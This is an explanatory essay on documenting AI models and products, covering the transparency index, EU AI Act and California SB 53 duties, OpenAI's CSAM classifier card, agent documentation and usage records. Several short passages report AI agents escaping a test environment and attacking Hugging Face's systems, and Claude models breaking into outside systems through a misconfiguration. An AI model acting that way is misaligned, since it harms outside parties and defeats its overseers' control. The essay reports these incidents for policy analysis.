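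In correspondence that EleutherAI quotes, the index's team replied to some of these points, saying that releasing weights helps a developer on six indicators and that a developer could earn points by stating that it does not store or sell user data. EleutherAI answered that GPT-4 had earned five of the six without releasing its weights, and that researchers should not have to disclaim things they obviously do not do. EleutherAI's argument is stronger on both points. On the first, an indicator does not reward openness if a closed model can pass it as easily as an open one.

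Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that companies might game the index, that yes-or-no scoring hides differences, and that large companies with more lawyers and writers have an advantage. EleutherAI complained that the researchers had listed such problems without changing the index's design to avoid them.

The 2025 edition addresses part of the criticism. It covers only companies, so the researchers no longer judge academic projects by the standards of a commercial service. Developers must now publish code and prompts to support a claim that outsiders can reproduce an evaluation. They can also get credit for explaining that a supplier holds the information. Lambert reviewed the new indicators before the researchers used them.

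Writer and AI21 Labs have so far scored far higher than Google, Meta and OpenAI, which are much larger, contrary to the prediction that rich companies would score highest. Disclosure takes effort, but the largest companies could easily have made that effort and chose not to. Releasing a model's weights is also no substitute for documenting it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released their models' weights and averaged only 30 points.

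Equal weighting remains a problem. Publishing an organization chart earns one point, the same as releasing the model's weights. Nine indicators cover computing power and its environmental effects, but only one covers train-test overlap, which affects how far readers can trust any capability score. Any other weighting would also be a matter of judgement, and a deployer, a copyright lawyer and a climate researcher would each choose a different one. The answers to individual indicators, which the researchers publish, are therefore more useful to readers than the total.

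The index also has no indicator specifically about disaggregated evaluation, so a company could score 100 without publishing any results by group. This is a notable gap for someone choosing a model, although every company in the 2025 edition disclosed which uses it permits and prohibits.

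## Documentation required by law in the European Union and California

Companies that score badly on the Foundation Model Transparency Index face no consequence worse than embarrassment. In 2025, the same was true of companies that released a model without a model card, as Google, OpenAI and xAI each did. The European Union and California now require some documentation by law. In the EU, most of it goes to regulators and business customers, largely in a standard form. California requires developers to publish their documentation but lets them decide most of what it contains.

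### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported on April 9, 2025 that this appeared to break promises the company had made to the US government and at international summits. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed on April 16, weeks after the model, and left tests for dangerous capabilities to a further report "coming soon". According to Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, Google said it publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing the company of breaking a commitment from a 2024 summit. The commitment was voluntary,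 so the lawmakers had little power to enforce it.

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025 and did not plan to write a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson's reason: "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". Some safety scores came out later, though customers had good reason to want them at launch. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports two scores for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on jailbreaks collected from people but only 0.23 on an academic test called StrongReject, where it did worse than some of OpenAI's other models.

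xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, the date given in Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a catalogue entry for the model. It still had no card on July 17, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The earliest version now available, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), carries the date August 20, six weeks after the release. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes it as the company's first model card.

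Google and OpenAI each defended themselves by citing their own rule for which kind of model should have documentation, but a law can set that rule instead.

### Which models the laws cover

Both laws determine which models they cover mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, and nobody has to agree on how capable the model is. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must then also assess and reduce that risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies above 10²⁶ operations, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency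 in Frontier AI Act*.

A common rule of thumb for language models is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Three invented models show where the lines fall:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | General-purpose | Not covered |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | General-purpose with systemic risk | Not covered |
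| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | General-purpose with systemic risk | Covered |

The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token, but many large models use only some of them. California also counts the compute used for any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer adds to an earlier model. The state's heaviest duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

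Training computation is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. A developer that finds a more efficient training method, or distils a large model into a small one, can produce a capable model below the threshold. Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether a model passes the threshold, because most leading companies keep the amount of computation secret. If SB 53 had applied to GPT-4.1, OpenAI's opinion about whether it was a frontier model would not have mattered, but nobody outside the company could have said whether its training had passed 10²⁶ operations. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether people other than the developer can verify whether they are met.

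Neither law requires much documentation for the modified models on Hugging Face. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For the smallest model in the table, that threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, far more than an individual would use for fine-tuning. The AI Act also exempts many free and open-source models from the documentation duties described below, unless they pose systemic risk.

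### What the AI Act requires developers to document

Under the Act, a developer must keep technical documentation ready for the Commission's AI Office, and must give a second set of information to "downstream providers", meaning firms that build the model into their own AI systems. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a voluntary way of doing both. Following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and developers who don't sign it still have to obey the Act. Signatories can use the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which puts everything in one place and marks who may see each answer:

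| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Firms building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy and intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Broad sources of data, and how the developer processed them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer selected data, and what it did about bias in them | Yes | Yes | No |
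| Amount of training data | To two significant figures | To one significant figure | No |
| Computation used for training | To two significant figures | Nearest power of ten | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes, if the developer can estimate it | Yes, if the developer can estimate it | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

The form has no column for the public. The code encourages developers to consider publishing some of their answers, but requires them to publish only contact details for requesting the information. The summary of training content is a separate, public document. Regulators receive information from the form only on request. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and ask only for items it strictly needs. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office.

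Developers must give firms that build on their models part of the documentation without being asked, but that part does not have to include the answer about bias in the training data. A firm that makes recruitment software may therefore not see that answer, even though it is likely to be the one testing for bias in hiring.

The form also has no field for test results. A separate chapter of the code covers the additional documentation for models with systemic risk. A firm can request any other information it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits in its own product, and a signatory must reply within 14 days except in unusual circumstances. For example, a company that summarizes hospital records could ask how often the model leaves out a drug allergy. If the developer has never measured this, the code does not make clear whether it must do so.

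The code's rules on updating documentation are stricter than any developers had agreed to before. A signatory must revise the documentation when relevant facts change, including when it updates the model, and must keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. Such a record would have helped researchers who found their Perspective API scores shifting, provided someone with access had been willing to share it.

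### How the form words an open-ended purpose

Suppose that the largest model in the table above is called Larch and that its developer sells access to it online. The form gives the developer a choice between describing what Larch is for and describing what its customers may not do with it. The developer could write:

| Field | If the developer lists what is suitable | If the developer lists what is not |
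|---|---|---|
| Intended uses (about 200 words) | Writing, summarizing and translating text; analysing data; helping programmers; customer support; other language tasks | No political advertising; no sexual content; no medical diagnosis unless a clinician reviews it |
| Types of system (up to 300 words) | Conversational assistants, programming tools, decision support | Systems that control vehicles or industrial machinery |
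| Acceptable use policy | A link, or a statement that none exists | The same |

Each row needs only one of the two columns. The second column excludes uses that EU or international law already bans, because the form covers only the restrictions a developer adds. The broad entry "Other language tasks" is consistent with the Commission's own examples of intended uses, which include "variety of natural language tasks, etc."

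The second column is easier to complete, as with any acceptable use policy. But the company with the hospital records can't learn from either column whether Larch summarizes them well. Its product falls under "summarizing" in the first column, and nothing in the second excludes it. In 2020, OpenAI listed two kinds of text for its summarization model because it had tested the model on those kinds. The European form does not link listed uses to evidence that the model is fit for them.

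The description of intended uses must match the developer's terms, instructions and sales material. If an advertisement for Larch promises to save doctors time on patient records, the developer can't leave that use off the list it gives the AI Office. Marketing departments tend to name more uses than lawyers do, so this rule may produce fuller answers than the form alone would. But a developer can write "N/A" if its licence is incompatible with listing intended or restricted uses, which could apply to permissive licences such as Apache 2.0.

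### California's transparency reports

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Larch's report could be short:

- Developer's website and a way for people to contact it: a link to each.
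- Release date: December 1, 2026.
- Languages: English, Spanish and 20 others.
- Kinds of output: text.
- Intended uses: general help with writing, analysis and programming.
- Restrictions on use: the developer's acceptable use policy.

The law gives no examples of intended uses and sets no minimum length or standard wording for describing them. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, states in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* that the model is not intended for "autonomous high-stakes decision-making" in fields such as medicine, law and finance "without appropriate human oversight" and checking by experts. This is sensible advice, but to decide how much oversight is appropriate, a deployer would need to know how often Grok 4.5 is wrong.

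A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its own safety framework. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. It does not include bias, poor medical summaries or unreliable translation. A system card that contains all the required information counts as a transparency report, so a company that publishes one does not need to write a separate report.

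The framework is a separate publication in which a large developer explains how it sets risk thresholds, tests against them and decides whether to release a model. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months, but need not publish them.

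Developers may redact trade secrets, material that other laws require them to withhold, and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers of a redacted report learn that something is missing but can't correct for it, as METR showed with the evidence Anthropic withheld from its risk report.

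No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers are also liable for false statements about following their own framework, and for failing to follow it. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, and only against large developers. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million has to publish a report but faces no fine under that section for failing to do so.

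### Enforcement up to December 2026

Besides imposing fines, the AI Office can now demand documents, test models and order changes. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the office's first requests for information went to more than 30 companies, but dates them about a week later than Mätzler does. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). None of these reports mentions a fine.

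Firms that build on a model are the only outsiders who routinely see any of its documentation, and they can also complain to the AI Office about what they receive. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, covers this complaints channel and the amendments known as the AI Omnibus. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, to December 2027 or August 2028, but the general-purpose rules became enforceable in August 2026 as planned. Companies building high-risk systems therefore have longer to comply, and perhaps less reason for now to press developers for better documentation.

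In California, a watchdog group made the first accusation, over GPT-5.3-Codex, which Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported in February. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a fuller accusation made in September. In its SB 53 framework, published in May, OpenAI had promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four risks: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, pointed out that the cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers.

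OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and it describes the newer document as explaining how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This is a fair answer for cyberattacks, since the card gives Astra the older policy's highest rating, "critical", and a tier number would add little. The answer is much weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess that risk.

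In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed the company in September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. Its first page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53.

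SB 53, California's AI safety law, did not cover the July attack. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls that a mistake in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Even if the law had covered the attack, the public would not have had a transparency report for models still under test, because the law requires one only when a developer deploys a model.

### Whether legal duties improve disclosure

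The European form makes disclosure comparable, but mainly for the AI Office. Developers who use it report parameters, data, computation and energy to the same precision, which is more than most of them have ever disclosed to the transparency index. A customer choosing between two models sees none of those numbers except a range for the parameters, and only if it builds products on the models. California's reports are public, but each company decides how to test for catastrophic risk and how to summarize the results, so two reports may have little in common beyond the release date and the list of languages.

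The lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that prosecutors could challenge misleading safety claims without SB 53, provided the company had made some. SB 53 ensures that large developers make such claims in writing. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's cards with a specific promise only because the law had required the company to publish one. That is the best evidence so far that the law works, even if a court decides that OpenAI complied.

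Fines give developers less reason to be careful in California than in the European Union. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.01% of revenue. Under the AI Act, the same company could owe 3%, or $300 million. Companies probably fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than California's penalty, so the California law protects least against companies that don't mind bad publicity.

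SB 53 creates a risk of minimal compliance because a company that promises less in its framework has fewer commitments it can violate. The framework that xAI published with its first model card in August 2025 accepted a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. AI Lab Watch objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A developer that met a standard like this could truthfully report that it had followed its framework, while OpenAI, which promised four separate ratings, was accused of breaking the law. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill called it "very light-touch" and noted that it set no particular standards for the disclosures. Given similar freedom under AB 2013, OpenAI published only a thin summary of its training data.

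Lawmakers had a reason to leave so much open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for better rules later. The argument for leaving requirements open is persuasive for tests of catastrophic risk, which have changed a great deal since 2023 and are still less reliable when models recognize them. It is less persuasive for plain facts like the computation used in training, which a company can report in one line whatever later research finds.

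The history of model cards supports both sides. If a legislature had made the 2019 template compulsory, developers might have filled in sections designed for classifiers while leaving out tests for weapons and cyberattacks. They would also have had to keep publishing error rates for different groups of people, which they largely stopped doing when it was voluntary. Neither the European form nor SB 53 requires those error rates. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier laws that also centre on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so more states may leave the error rates out of their requirements.

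For deployers, the most promising provision in either law is probably the 14-day reply in the European code, because it addresses a use somebody already has in mind. At present, only the firm that asked gets the answer, so the next firm with the same question has to ask again. If developers published their answers, with trade secrets and customers' names removed, they would gradually build a record of particular uses that no developer could have written in advance.

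## Documenting deployed products: a classifier, AI agents and records of actual use

A hospital that asks how often a model leaves out drug allergies wants to know about one product rather than the model in general. One response is to document each product separately, since its maker knows the task and the users. This works very well for a classifier with a single job and less well for AI agents, which can be almost as open-ended as the models inside them. Companies can also study how people use their models instead of trying to predict it.

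### Whether safety belongs to the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that most safety questions cannot be answered without specifying where and how people will use a model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to lure the reader to a harmful web page or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file. A model asked to write it has no access to the file, so it cannot distinguish the criminal's request from one for an ordinary office message, and its developer could prevent it from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing any emails.

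Disinformation raises the same difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Someone could therefore ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards. A high refusal rate for openly malicious requests would not stop them, because they need not reveal their purpose.

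Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences outside the model, for example in email scanners. They would still have experts attack models before release, but mainly for early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They would prefer outsiders to lead this work because developers have a reason to avoid it. If a developer discovered that its model was useful for hacking and could not prevent this, it would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

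They accept some exceptions. A sexual image of a child is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to make one. They also limit their argument mainly to misuse and think it makes sense to study models themselves for mistakes in legal or medical advice. That is a large concession for documentation, because deployers consult a card mostly to learn how often a model is wrong.

*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Some dangerous abilities stay with the model wherever it is used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses "upstream" for work on these abilities, including whether a model can evade human control. It contrasts this work with traditional safety engineering,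 which assesses a self-driving car, for example, for particular roads, speed limits and weather.

If each deployer had to test for dangers that come from the underlying model, thousands of firms would repeat expensive work that the developer could do once. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example also depends on the model being given only the email. An agent that researches the victim, writes the email and builds the web page has far more evidence of what the user intends, although a careful criminal could reduce that evidence by dividing the work between several accounts.

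The two positions are compatible if the developer documents the abilities that every product inherits from the model, and the maker of each product documents its task, users and safeguards. European law already partly reflects this division by requiring developers to inform the firms that build on their models.

### A classifier with one task

OpenAI's *CSAM Image Classifier Model Card*, published on November 16, 2026, documents a model that estimates whether an image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Platforms can recognize known abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of digital fingerprints. New images have no fingerprint in the database, so platforms use classifiers to find them, and trained staff review what the classifiers flag.

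No maker of such a classifier had published a model card before. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) had asked for one in April, in *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. Mitchell is the lead author of the original model card proposal. The article lists basic facts that platform engineers usually could not find out, such as how often a classifier misses AI-generated images and whether it works equally well for different skin tones. Often they could not even learn whether the developer had trained it on confirmed abuse images or had combined a nudity detector with an age estimator. These two methods fail on different images, so a platform needs to know which one it is buying.

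OpenAI's card has most of the sections in the 2019 template, including intended uses, definitions, dataset composition, results by group and known limitations. It also has sections on tests with real uploads and on how OpenAI chose the version it launched. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that receives reports of such images, helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on material from past cases.

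The table's results by race come from *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues including Mitchell, 2026). The other figures come from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026).

| Result | Who tested | What a platform can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| 48% fewer flags than OpenAI's existing tool, for about the same number of abusive images found | OpenAI | How much reviewing the new classifier might save |
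| Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material | fal | How far to trust the highest scores |
| One in four flagged cases led to a ban | invideo AI | How often a flag led to action under that company's rules |
| The classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations | SafetyKit | How much of one kind of material it finds |
| It detected 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, and 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported | OpenAI | Whose abuse it is most likely to miss |

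If a classifier finds the same abusive images with 48% fewer flags, each flag is 1 / 0.52 = 1.9 times as likely to be right. This is consistent with OpenAI's report that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The three companies that tested the classifier early measured different things, so their percentages can't be compared. invideo AI's figure of one in four could reflect its policy on bans as much as the classifier's accuracy.

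A platform deciding how many reviewers to hire needs the classifier's precision, the share of flagged images that really are abusive. Like the smile detector's false discovery rate, it depends on how common the target is. Suppose that a classifier detects 85% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

| | Abusive images | Other images | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
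| Test set | 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,250 | 5 | 99.9% |
| Platform's uploads | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 850 | 9,999 | 7.8% |

The classifier is the same in both rows, but a platform that planned its staffing from the test set would be overwhelmed by false alarms. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) credits OpenAI with explaining this effect in the card. The praise is not entirely disinterested, because ROOST, a nonprofit that makes free safety software, integrated the classifier into one of its products at launch, and its founding president, Camille François, co-wrote the assessment by Rodriguez and colleagues.

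The same assessment nevertheless highlights the card's most damaging result. Out of 1,000 abuse images tagged as Black, the classifier would miss about 387, compared with 97 to 155 for the other groups. If the test images are representative, platforms that rely on the classifier will leave Black children less protected. A platform that knows this can add a second detection tool, or lower the threshold for sending images to reviewers and pay for the extra reviewing. It could not easily lower the threshold only for images of Black children, because it would need another classifier to sort the images by race, and that classifier would also make errors.

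OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video, and it acknowledges weaker results for the youngest children. Rodriguez and colleagues want the company to investigate what causes the racial gap and show an improvement. They also point out that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance. A card that reported results by skin tone might help explain the gap.

Platforms also can't compare the 61.3% with results for other classifiers, because their makers publish no cards. Outsiders can't run the comparison themselves, since possessing the test images is a crime in most countries. François and colleagues suggest that a trusted body such as NCMEC keep a secure set of verified images. Developers would submit their classifiers to it and receive results by group in a standard format, without seeing the images. OpenAI likewise calls for shared, independent tests in its card.

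Most of this card was possible because the classifier has a fixed task. OpenAI could define what the classifier should detect, have experts label examples, choose groups that matter for child protection, and advise a known kind of user on what to do with a score. The assumptions behind the 2019 cards for a smile detector and a toxicity classifier also hold reasonably well here, though people who produce abuse images will keep changing what the classifier has to recognize.

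However, a fixed task does not guarantee a card, since other companies had sold classifiers for the same task without publishing one. François and colleagues attribute this to a market with fewer than five commercial products for detecting new abuse images, few buyers and high switching costs. No company wanted to be first to publish imperfect figures, because critics would have nothing to compare them with. OpenAI gives its classifier away, so it may have had less to lose commercially.

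Some people in the field also worry that a card could help offenders avoid detection. François and colleagues answer that offenders look for weaknesses anyway, and that platforms should have several layers of defence. Their answer is convincing for error rates by age or race, which platforms need and offenders can do little with, but less so for a detailed account of which images escape detection. OpenAI could share that account privately with approved users.

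### Agents built on documented models

An AI agent uses a model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools, such as a web browser or an email account. Agents are the products whose behaviour can differ most from what the model's card describes. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, including chat assistants, browser agents and platforms for businesses to build their own agents.

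Seven researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent, or 1,350 in total. According to the AI Agent Index website, the facts fall into six groups:

- the product
- the company and who is accountable
- technical capabilities
- autonomy and human control
- interaction with other systems
- safety, evaluation and impact

At least one other researcher reviewed every entry, and the team resolved 37 discrepancies by discussion.

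Safety and evaluation documents specific to the agent had been published for only four of the 30 agents, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The AI Agent Index website reports that nine had published capability benchmark results and that 15 of the 30 developers had a general safety framework. A general framework doesn't show whether a particular agent will make mistakes such as buying the wrong plane ticket.

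Documentation was also scarce for agents that act with little supervision. Press-News.org's *Study: Only 4 of 30 Leading AI Agents Publish Agent-Specific Safety Documents* (2026) reports that the researchers found no public information on browser agents for 64% of the safety fields. Developers disclosed an evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents.

Staufer and colleagues used only public information, so a blank field does not prove that a company did not run a test. Some companies may share results privately with business customers. But members of the public who use these agents cannot see those results, so the tests do not help them choose a product. The figures also describe the agents of 2025, and developers have released many since.

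A card for the underlying model cannot fill the gap, because the maker of the agent adds parts that change what a mistake can do:

| What the agent's maker adds | Why it matters | What users need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent can send messages, run programs or spend money | Which tools it has and what each can change |
| Memory | A false statement or malicious instruction that the agent stores today may affect its work next month | What it keeps, for how long, and how to delete it |
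| Permissions | The agent may act through the user's own accounts | Which accounts it can reach, which actions need approval, and how to stop it |

Suppose two products use the same model. One reads a customer's email and suggests replies, which the customer can correct before sending. The other answers suppliers and pays their invoices overnight. If the model misreads an invoice equally often in both, the error produces a bad draft in the first product and loses money in the second.

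The risk of a serious mistake also depends on how many steps an agent takes without a check. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in 1% of steps, and the mistakes are independent. Someone who checks every step has a chance to catch each mistake. An agent that completes 50 steps without a check has about a 40% chance of making at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The model's developer could publish the 1% figure, but only the agent's maker knows how many steps a typical task takes and where a person can intervene.

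The index grades autonomy from level 1 to level 5. Chat agents, which wait for the user after each turn, are at levels 1 to 3. Browser agents are at levels 4 and 5, with limited opportunities to intervene during a task. On business platforms, people configure an agent at level 1 or 2, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5. An event triggers it, and it works without anyone's involvement. A platform's documentation could therefore describe close human control during setup and still mislead customers about how autonomous the finished agent is.

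Developers of general-purpose models do test some of this, as Anthropic does with hidden instructions. Their results are a useful starting point for another firm's product, but that firm may connect the model to different tools and accounts. The configuration error that let Claude models break into outside systems could not have appeared in any model card, but a record of the test environment's actual permissions might have revealed it.

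A browser agent can attempt almost anything people do on the web, so its maker, like the model's developer, cannot list every task. But the maker knows which tools, memory and permissions it added, so it could describe these completely. It could also test the agent on a sample of common and high-risk tasks and state which kinds of task it did not test. On business platforms, the customer would have to document the settings it chooses.

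### How companies study actual use

When nobody can list a model's uses in advance, a company can look at how people used its earlier models. Pratt and Tanjaya's *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* gives Anthropic's Clio and Economic Index as early examples. Clio uses Claude to summarize conversations, group similar ones and label each group, so that staff can see patterns without reading private chats. The Economic Index uses such methods to sort conversations by the kind of work they help with.

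Outside researchers have to find users who will share their conversations. WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access to the chatbot in return for letting their conversations be recorded. Researchers can read these conversations in full, which they can't do when a company publishes only a summary. But people who accept such an offer may not use ChatGPT as its paying customers do, and few would accept it for confidential work.

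Threat reports concentrate on misuse. An AI company investigates suspicious accounts, stops the activity and publishes selected cases. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that catching misuse this way is easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can consider hundreds of requests from one account together and may be able to connect them to an attack that has already happened. Neither kind of evidence is available to a model when it is asked to write a phishing email, for example.

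Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes a domestic surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) also mentions cases involving software for electronic warfare in China and weapons guidance in Yemen. In a field for intended uses, a developer would probably have written "programming", which covers all of this work but is too general for readers to infer any of it. An acceptable use policy might have banned the work, but readers would not learn from the ban that people were doing it.

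### What records of use leave out

Records of actual use come too late for the first people affected. A developer can use records from one model to write the card for the next, and this should work well for stable uses such as translation or customer support. It works less well when a new model has new abilities, because nobody could have used the old model for tasks it couldn't do.

The company also chooses the categories. If it sorts conversations by occupation, work on a surveillance system may appear under software development, along with millions of harmless requests. Sorting by possible harm would reveal that work but could hide how many people rely on the model for medical advice. A company that publishes only large groups of conversations to protect people's privacy will also leave out rare uses, some of which can be very dangerous.

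Threat reports are poor evidence of how common misuse is, since a company can only publish cases it has caught. If one report has 10 cases and the next has 20, misuse may have doubled or the company may have become better at finding it. ROOST makes a similar point about child abuse hotlines, whose figures reflect how much abuse people detect and report, not how much occurs. A company could make its threat reports more informative by describing how it searched, how many accounts it examined and whether its methods had changed since the previous report.

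Open-weight models leave no central record of their use. Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence that anyone tracks and shares how people use them. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring everyone who hosts a model, whether open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. That would cover companies that host open models for customers, but not someone who runs a copy on a private computer. Surveys can reach some of those people, although anyone with something to hide has little reason to answer truthfully.

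Even a complete record of use would show only what people asked the model to do, not how well it did it. A hospital might be reassured to learn that thousands of others use a model to summarize patient records, even if none of them has measured its errors. Usage records are more useful for deciding what to test. If 0.5% of a billion conversations, or five million, concern medication, the developer has good reason to measure how accurately its model answers such questions.

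### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, published Pratt and Tanjaya's report. They recommend that developers and the firms that build on their models share information about use, including:

- use by country, by economic sector and by task, with high-risk sectors included
- the total time people spend in conversations
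- the products that other firms have built on the model
- records of activity, shared with trusted third parties where publication would be unsafe

They suggest that firms with finished products collect much of this information and that model developers combine and publish it. This arrangement makes sense because each has only part of the information. A developer may see millions of requests from a recruitment company without knowing what happens to the applicants. The recruitment company knows more about the applicants, but privacy law, contracts or fear of competitors may prevent it from sharing that information.

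Besides usage, the recommendations cover the effects of AI on society, such as changes in jobs and energy use; safety incidents and policy violations; and user feedback. Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers already collect some of this information but generally do not share it, even in summary. Anthropic's usage reports were an exception among companies that keep their models' weights private.

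The report attributes this partly to missing standards, which let each company argue that documentation is someone else's job. Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets and about legal trouble if they describe harm frankly. Pratt and Tanjaya want them to publish summaries of what they already know while industry, researchers and civil society agree on common standards. Researchers would get access to more detailed data under contracts, with legal protection and tools for obtaining users' consent. Governments would consider rules where companies' interests conflict with the public's.

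Starting with existing data is a sensible way to avoid years of argument over a perfect template. But voluntary sharing matters most when a company discovers a harmful use, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to keep quiet. A legal duty to report use in a few high-risk sectors, such as health and hiring, would be easier to justify than a duty to publish everything. It would also spare small firms from building a reporting system for harmless products.

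Allison-Hope and Wallace, who have both worked on corporate reporting about climate and human rights, want AI companies to publish reports on a regular schedule, using the same methods each year and formats that readers can compare across companies. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, which is a client of Allison-Hope's. They also argue that companies should decide who each report is for, because investors, regulators and business customers make different decisions. A hospital, for instance, would want use and errors broken down by medical task, which an investor would probably never read.

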